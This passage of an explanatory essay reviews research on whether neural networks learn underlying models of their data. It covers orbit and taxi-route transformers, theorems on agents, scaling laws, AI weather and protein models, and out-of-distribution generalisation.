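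That comparison method had an advantage. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about that mass, because the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to infer how the force varied with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits around each other reveal both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

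### A network that encodes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, which are random before training, so neighbouring intervals start out as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that after training, the best linear readout of these lists explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. With distances this inaccurate, a network can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

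In a smaller experiment with sine waves, they measured how this depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of intervals V:

unexplained share ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33.

Using an eighth as many intervals therefore reduces the unexplained share about 16-fold, but it also makes the positions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulated. The network's predictions become its later inputs, so small errors soon send the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set.

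What this improved network learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a linear readout of its internal activity explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's axes and orientation, but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. With just the two latest positions, the readout explained 99.9% of the variation in the forces and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's axes and orientation.

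The equation of motion suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

A network that receives only two positions can compute the first two terms by simple arithmetic. To predict more accurately, it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

### Whether the modeller supplied the missing assumption

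Liu and colleagues consider their changes minimal because none of them refers to gravity. That description is fair for continuous coordinates and noise, which would suit many kinds of physical data. These two changes also show that the original failure came partly from one way of encoding positions, and isn't evidence that transformers in general can't learn such structure.

The limit of two positions is harder to defend as a general-purpose choice. Liu and colleagues chose it because they already knew that Newton's law is a second-order differential equation, in which the current and previous positions determine the next one. The limit led the network to learn forces by preventing it from fitting ellipses. The network with 100 positions predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest prediction error would have chosen the one that had learned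 ellipses.

Their data were also simpler. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so its position alone determined its acceleration. In the earlier study, the sun's mass varied from half to five times that of our own sun, so a network would need a third position to infer how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear readout requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. A successful readout also doesn't mean that the network would use the forces in a new task.

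The ellipse-fitting network still succeeded in using a real regularity rather than memorised positions. A single planet around a fixed sun follows an exact ellipse, so a few numbers describe the whole orbit, and the network found this description without labels.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that understanding comes in degrees. On his account, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions of that property. By this standard, the ellipse-fitter understands planetary paths but not forces. Freeborn expects such partial understanding to be typical of deep networks. He calls their understanding "fractured" because it consists of locally reliable pieces that aren't unified by a few general principles.

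Whether a network computes forces or fits an ellipse to past positions matters when something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a planet is moving in a circle and a push along its path raises its speed by 10%. By Newton's laws, its new orbit reaches 1.53 times its original distance from the sun. A network that computes forces needs only two positions from after the push to predict the new path correctly. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix positions from the old and new orbits until the old ones dropped out of its input. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on mechanisms are necessary for generalising far outside the training data, but their experiments don't test this.

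### Testing how a model generalises to new tasks

Predicting forces is a special case of a test that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. The probe tests whether a model generalises according to the true state of the system when it learns a new task from a few examples. The state is whatever determines which continuations are possible.

One of their test systems is a walker on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1 and can move left (L), move right (R) or stay. The sequences R and RRL both lead to position 2, whereas RR leads to position 3. The probe works as follows:

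1. Assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences, each with the label of its final position.
3. Record the labels the copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different data sets.

One measure, R-IB, is how consistently the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, such as R and RRL. The other, D-IB, is how well it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. Vafa and colleagues scaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that labels every sequence 0 would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB.

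They applied the probe to the line and to Othello, where the state is the board. The table compares networks trained to predict moves with networks that had no earlier training. The LSTM is an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
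| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal moves over 99% of the time in both systems. But training on Othello didn't raise either of the transformer's scores, and it made the transformer treat different boards more alike.

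Much of this came from boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of such boards, compared with 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves. A network fine-tuned to output the board itself often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right. Training on next moves rewards a network for predicting legal moves, and many details of the board don't affect which moves are legal.

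The same study also contains evidence that the networks learned more about the board than these scores reflect. When fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. This fits with the earlier experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. Random labels may also be an unfair test, because they are unrelated to anything on the board. A model that tends to give similar boards similar labels would score poorly on D-IB, although that tendency is sensible for most real questions about Othello.

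### A map of Manhattan

Another reason legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model is that a model can almost always make them without coming close to learning the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. The paper also proves that a model has recovered all the rules if its possible next tokens are exactly the valid ones after every valid sequence, but this result does not extend to models that only come close to meeting that condition.

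To test this on a larger system, the group turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences that gave the start and destination, then the directions travelled, such as north or south-west. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer trained on shortest routes and another on random walks between intersections. Nearly all the turns the two transformers predicted were legal. For new pairs of intersections, 97% of the routes from the transformer trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

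If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be valid for both. On a test of this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A second test added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid.

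| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's journeys. The map contained impossible streets that crossed over others, and they concluded that even this network was far from recovering the real map.

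In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity with at least 90% accuracy when the taxi was there. A linear readout correctly identified the next intersection for 89% of legal moves from intersections it hadn't been fitted on. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

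They traced the network's mistakes to losing track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a journey has already been long but is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another can take over. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of ordinary test journeys without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test from 63% to 72%.

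Neither accurate nor illegal turns settled whether a network had learned the map. For the network trained on shortest routes, however, both its turns and its internal activity suggest that it learned little of the map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activity. Both networks learned from the same city by the same method, but shortest routes provide far less information about the alternatives at each intersection. A network can predict such routes very well while learning little of the map that produced them.

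### When competence requires a model

Several theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion, that sufficiently capable systems must have learned how their environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one about agents, which are systems that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. If an agent is good enough at multi-step goals, anyone can use its choices to reconstruct the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities are what the paper means by *world model*, though the term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

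The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability p. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals for the next 100 pulls, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If p is 0.8, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 79 and "at most k" from 80 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals p.

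Real agents make mistakes. Suppose that an agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence. The error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The bet on 100 pulls has 201 sub-goals. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the error is at most about 0.04.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that don't change. The agent must also see the full state and act without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two conditions and reduced the number of goals the agent must handle. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal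 nothing about the probabilities.

These results don't contradict the orbit and taxi experiments. The orbit network takes no actions, and the network trained on shortest routes fails as soon as detours appear, so it isn't competent in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem assumes competence and doesn't show that training will produce it. This is a strong assumption, because choosing well between bets on how often a door will open already requires something close to knowing the probability. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's choices encode a model, but that the agent need not use it to plan.

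Even an agent that meets these conditions may not know whether X causes Y. If the two variables change at the same time, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are usually compatible with either direction, and the agent can achieve its goals without knowing which is right. But the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model if it continues to make good decisions after interventions such as do(X = 1). The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with a very wide range of interventions and knows which one has occurred, and that its decisions don't affect the environment. The agent can't have learned the direction of cause from passively collected pairs of X and Y alone. That information has to come from experiments or built-in assumptions.

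## One method on many kinds of data: proteins, weather, genomes, tables and video

Altman's phrase "any distribution of data" also implies that one method works on text, images, weather and proteins without a new design for each. Part of the evidence is that, as networks and datasets grow, the loss falls along the same kind of curve on very different data. Researchers call these curves scaling laws.

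*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a widely used version for text. A language model with N weights that trains on D tokens has an average loss per token of about

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The loss is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the constants come from a fit to many training runs. The first number, 1.69 nats or 2.44 bits, is the estimated minimum loss. Even a perfect model would have some loss because it can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next, just as no model can predict the first three bits of an even string. The term with N is the extra loss of the best network with only N weights. The term with D is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, once each.

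With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.44 + 0.12 + 0.24 = 2.8 bits per token. Halving the size term takes about eight times as many weights, and halving the data term about 12 times as many tokens.

Two years earlier, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, had found curves of this type for images, video and computer-generated maths problems. They used nearly the same transformer throughout, changing little besides its width, depth and learning rate. The table gives their results for model size, where "reducible" loss is the part above the floor.

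| Data | Floor, bits per token | Exponent of N | Increase in weights that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 4.50 | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 3.17 | 0.13 | about 200 times |
| Video | 1.46 | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Maths problems | 0.40 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Text | no estimate | 0.07 | about 20,000 times (total loss) |

By these formulas, a model with a billion weights comes within about 5 bits of the floor for a whole 8 by 8 image, which takes about 870 bits in total. For a 32 by 32 image, the gap is still more than 500 bits.

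Later studies found similar curves for other kinds of models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to text models that use diffusion and found exponents similar to those of next-token models. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs of weather model on the same data. For the best design, processing ten times as much data cut the loss by a factor of up to 3.2.

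Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor of the loss curve as the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss above it as the KL divergence between the data and the model. This requires assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the distribution exactly, which is the claim in dispute. Without that assumption, the floor can be higher than the entropy. For example, a source that prints 100 random bits followed by the parity of a hidden ten of them has an entropy of 100 bits, but the loss of a network that never finds the parity rule levels off at 101. A smooth curve is good evidence that more resources will keep helping, but not that the model is approaching the true distribution.

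Nobody has fully explained the curves either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions why the loss follows a power law and what determines the exponent. The data clearly matter, since Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent for text from the text's statistics alone. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) recounts an early finding that the exponent depends strongly on the task, while the network's design mostly shifts the curve up or down. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the exponent for data ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 across designs on the same task.

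### Low average error and rare weather

Average error can fall while errors on rare cases grow. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a violent storm with a squared error of 100, and all other cases have a squared error of 1. The average is 1.01. If a new model lowers the ordinary error to 0.9 but doubles the storm error to 200, the average falls to 0.92, so training to minimize the average would favor the new model.

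AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere from 1979 onwards. They typically predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then use that prediction as input for the next step. On standard measures, they now match or beat forecasts from physics-based simulations. Yet *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that one of them, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than simulations overall but did worse on the rare tracks with a sudden turn.

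Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when the training data contains no strong storms. They trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly excludes cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples, but only ones without strong storms. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

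All three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather. The full and control versions also forecast the strengthening of the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When its forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any it had trained on, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

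Two more versions of FourCastNet trained on data that left out strong cyclones in only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones, and for three of the 13 Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as with the full training data. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from strong storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

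Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. Around a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference should balance the outward forces that come from the wind's circular path and the Earth's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from it, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravitational acceleration and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even after full training.

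### Forecasts that give probabilities

FourCastNet produces a single forecast for each starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three other models of this type underestimated how often, and by how much, weather would break local records. The error grew with the size of the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect forecaster would show this pattern. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, the single forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 31°C, which is 9 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40°C.

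A fairer test is whether a model gives the right probability to a record. Newer AI models can estimate this probability because they produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based IFS ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. It uses temperatures over land in 2022 and defines records as values above the 1979–2017 maximum. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not.

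| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | (reference) | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021, so it may have included some temperatures above those thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only values beyond the extremes of 1979–2021. Their four AI ensembles still beat IFS on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range from two to ten days. The advantage grew as heat records became more extreme, but shrank as wind records became more extreme.

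How AI and physics-based models compare also depends on the choice of score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models usually look better if researchers examine only cases where an extreme occurred, while AI models look better if false alarms count heavily. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted all single forecasts in the same way and found that those from the AI models GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

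These results largely rebut the claim that AI weather models fail as soon as a record is broken. The finding of the cyclone experiment still stands, because a local record is a milder test. A July temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, and the model has trained on data from Madrid. Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for the whole world.

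Newer models with strong storms in their training data forecast cyclones well, though not in every respect. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave a higher probability to the actual positions than IFS did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But its peak winds were too weak and further from the reference data than those of IFS. One likely reason is that ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. It forecasts tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models with the same accuracy, and it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. It has run live since June 2025.

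### Proteins with altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that predicts how a protein and the molecules attached to it fit together in space. Drug designers are interested in the small molecules, called ligands. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that on a standard test AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the correct position. The best earlier deep learning method placed 38% that accurately. When the part of the protein where the ligand binds is given, AlphaFold 3 reaches over 93%, compared with about 60% for a physics-based program.

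Masters and colleagues then changed the proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and altered the amino acids that touch it in three ways:

1. They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the contacts that hold ATP in place.
2. They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space where ATP would go.
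3. They replaced each one with an amino acid that has very different properties.

After the change to glycine, AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the site in much the same way. After the change to phenylalanine, some predictions shifted, but two models left ATP entirely inside the site, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms. The training data included a structure of CDK2 with ATP, but none of MEK1 with the chosen ligand. On MEK1, three of the four models again kept the ligand almost in place.

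The researchers repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever change they made, more than half of the originally correct predictions kept the same ligand position. Among its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the natural proteins and still placed 42% to 52% in the same position after the changes.

The models probably predict where ATP goes from the protein's overall shape, without working out the forces. This shortcut works in nature because a protein with CDK2's overall shape almost always has a site that fits ATP. Evolution rarely produces a protein that has lost only its binding site, so the training data can't distinguish a model that uses this shortcut from one that has learned the forces. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, and known structures of complexes mostly show ligands that do bind. That may excuse placing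 a ligand in an empty site, but it doesn't excuse overlapping atoms.

The models showed some sensitivity to chemistry. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which made it bulkier and weakened its bonds with the protein. One model moved the sugar out of its binding site immediately, while AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

A later benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that the accuracy of cofolding models depends strongly on how similar a test case is to their training data. It attributes much of the problem to having too little data for the vast number of possible molecules. Predicted structures can still be useful. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, searches for new ligands that scored the fit with physics-inspired formulas worked about as well with protein shapes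 from the earlier AlphaFold 2 as with experimental ones.

### From genomes to cells

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) applies next-token prediction to DNA, with each of the four letters as a token. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life. Without any training on medical labels, it can help to identify harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, because it gives them lower probability than harmless ones. Organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so the DNA in the training data already contains information about which mutations are harmful.

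For safety reasons, the developers of Evo 2 trained it without DNA from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model predicts these viral sequences poorly, so training on trillions of DNA letters from other organisms didn't make up for the omission.

Deep learning has done much less well at predicting what happens in a cell when a gene is switched off. The usual data are counts of how active each gene is in individual cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models pretrained on large, general collections of cells, and two other deep learning models. None of the seven did better than deliberately simple methods.

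*Systema* tests one such simple method. To predict a gene's activity after researchers alter genes X and Y together, the method averages that gene's activity when only X was altered and when only Y was altered. For a gene that no training experiment altered, it uses the average over all altered cells. On ten datasets, the method was about as accurate as three established deep learning methods. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the best deep learning models.

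*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the dispute as unresolved. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a simple method also did well on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

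Researchers can set a gene's activity to zero in a foundation model's input and record what the model predicts for the other genes. If the model learned from undisturbed cells, the predictions show what cells with little activity in that gene usually look like. They don't necessarily show what happens when someone forces the activity to zero, just as we can't tell from pairs of X and Y which one causes the other.

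### Tables

Tables of patients, customers or flights have no common vocabulary, and a column in one may have no counterpart in another. Decision trees long outperformed neural networks on this kind of data, including the 16 tables that Teney and colleagues used.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of TabPFN, a transformer for small tables. It takes in a table of examples with known answers, together with the rows to predict, and produces all the predictions without changing its weights. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods, including tree-based ones, did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5, released later in 2025, extended the range to 50,000 rows.

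TabPFN trained on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. A program generated each table from a random network of causes and effects. Through gradient descent, TabPFN therefore learned a procedure for making predictions from tables rather than the distribution of any particular real table. The developers' choice of simulated causes gave that procedure its inductive bias. By the no-free-lunch theorem, TabPFN can do well on real tables only because many of them resemble the simulated ones.

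### Video and the laws of motion

Video generators produce convincing scenes of falling, bouncing and splashing objects. Some can also do tasks they weren't trained for. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) reports that Google's Veo 3, given an image and an instruction, outlined objects and solved simple mazes by generating a video.

It is hard to check from internet video whether such models learn laws of motion. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated videos of balls that moved in a straight line, collided or flew in an arc. More data and larger models made the predicted motion almost exact for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and neither more data nor larger models reliably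 reduced them.

The mistakes resembled training examples. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a model given a medium-speed ball tended to make it slow or fast. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a blue ball into a blue square. It was matching the new case to the most similar training example, with colour counting for more than shape.

The networks did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a simulator with eight types of object, when the researchers increased the number of combinations in training from six to 60, the share of videos of unseen combinations that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. Broader data helped here, and commercial models learn from far broader data than any of these simulations provide. But the simple motion tests are a reason not to infer from realistic video that a model has learned a physical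 law, because uniform motion is about as simple as a law can be, and the networks had millions of examples of it.

### Where the domain knowledge comes from

The less specialists have to add for each kind of data, the more general the method is. In weather forecasting, they apparently need to add little to the network itself. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, used a standard transformer from image processing and made only a few changes for weather, such as giving it positions on the globe and joining the left and right edges of the map. It matched GraphCast, a specialised design, using by their estimate less than a tenth of the computation.

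But a network trained on ERA5 learns partly from the output of known equations, because ERA5 comes from a physics-based simulation that its makers continually correct with observations. Most AI forecasts also start from an atmospheric state that such a system has calculated. Some models now forecast directly from observations, which reduces their dependence on simulation.

Protein models have moved in the same direction. Masters and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3 dropped several parts of AlphaFold 2 that were specific to protein chemistry, such as a penalty for impossible arrangements of atoms, and relies less on evolutionary data. But models of this family still use more than the protein's own sequence. They use alignments, which are sets of related proteins from many species. Two positions that tend to mutate together across these proteins often touch in the folded shape, so alignments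 partly make up for the missing record of how the protein folded. The models can also use known structures as templates, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

Nearly all the domain knowledge in TabPFN is in the simulated tables it trains on. Each of these fields uses the same general method, training a large network by gradient descent, but people still choose the training data. That choice can matter as much as a design choice, as the cyclone database did for wind speeds.

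The method works best where data are plentiful, cover the relevant cases densely and come from a source that stays the same. Ordinary weather meets all three conditions, because the same physical laws produce every day's weather and ERA5 has hourly records for more than four decades. Hassabis's idea that stable natural systems have learnable patterns fits this success. Coverage is thin for strong cyclones and thinner still for unusual ligands, while switching off a gene changes the source that produces the data.

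Developers can build larger weather models, but they have only one history of the Earth's atmosphere to train them on. Subramanian and colleagues extended their scaling law to a model with 1.24 billion weights, which had to go through the training data about 14 times. Its loss levelled off above the predicted value, most likely because the model was overfitting to the repeated data.

Making a network larger also doesn't by itself make it generalize to cases missing from its training data. Henighan and colleagues tested their models on maths problems harder than those in training. Larger models solved more of them, but size made no difference among models that did equally well on problems like those in training.

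## Language and reasoning models on problems unlike their training data

Harder maths problems are only one way for a test to differ from the training data. Suppose a network trains on a million sums of two four-digit numbers, out of 81 million possible ones. A test could then include:

1. New items. The sum 4357 + 8936 probably wasn't among the million, but the same source could have produced it.
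2. New combinations. Perhaps the source never pairs a first number that starts with 4 with a second number that starts with 8, although it often produces each of them separately.
3. Greater length, such as sums of 20-digit numbers.
4. New rules. If "+" now means "add the numbers and subtract 2", the answer to 4357 + 8936 is 13,291 instead of 13,293.

New items test ordinary generalisation. The other three test generalisation outside the training distribution, but whether a problem is outside it depends on how one describes the problem. In addition as taught in school, each column is one of only 200 cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), and a training set of a million sums contains all of them many times. A 20-digit sum adds no new cases, so only the number of columns is new to a learner that works column by column, but the entire problem is new to one that stores whole sums.

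*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version of GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, in which every problem redefines the four arithmetic operations. For example, "+" might mean a + b − 2. The prompt gives the new definitions both in training and in the test, so a model trained this way has had plenty of practice at following new definitions, even though it has never seen the particular ones in the test.

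### Outside the hull of the data

A common definition of "outside" the training data uses the data's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of training items with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of three points on a sheet of paper is the triangle with those points as its corners. Predictions for points inside the hull are called interpolation, and those for points outside it are called extrapolation.

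People often assume that networks work well because they interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on data with more than about 100 dimensions they almost never do. For points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall in the hull of N earlier ones only if N is greater than about

2^(d/2)/d.

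For 100 dimensions that is 11 trillion points. For a small image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels, it would be about 10¹¹⁵.

Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so the group tested them too. They represented each image by numbers taken from inside a trained image network. With 10 numbers per image, at least 90% of test images were in the hull of the training images. With 30, 14% of handwritten digits and at most 1% of photographs were. Networks classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions, even new samples from the same source require extrapolation in this sense.

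The hull is a poor guide, as a circle shows. No point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so every new point is outside the hull of the earlier ones, even if it lies between two close neighbours. The same is true of the four-bit strings, which are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. The missing string 0101 and the invalid string 0111 are therefore both outside the hull of the five training strings.

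How far a test image is from the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether it is outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test photographs are outside the hull but much closer to it than they would be with all their pixels shuffled. The argument from hulls therefore refutes only the literal claim that networks average their training data, and leaves open whether they can handle problems that are far from that data in some more relevant way.

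### Why sceptics expected networks to fail

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests discussed below, uses "interpolation" in the looser sense of the circle example, to mean moving along a curved surface between known points. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a language model as an "interpolative database" that stores millions of small text-processing programs and retrieves the one the prompt points to. On this account, success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex it is. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the trick question that compares one kilo of each.

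Chollet calls this local generalisation, and contrasts it with the human ability to handle situations with little or no data. A deep network might need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers with a theory of physics need one or a few. He therefore distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire skill. A student who has memorised three years of exam papers has skill, but a teacher can only find out whether the student understands the subject by setting a new problem.

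The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a more specific argument about extrapolation since the 1990s. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. Given 0111, people who have seen 0110 → 0110 and 1000 → 1000 expect the answer 0111, but the network outputs 0110. In gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so weights attached to an input that is always 0 never change. What the network learns about the first three digits doesn't apply to the last one.

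Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that nothing in gradient descent makes a network prefer solutions that generalise well. The experiments with random weights partly support him, since they trace the preference for simple functions mostly to the network's design. But trained networks still have that preference, so his point doesn't show that they generalise badly.

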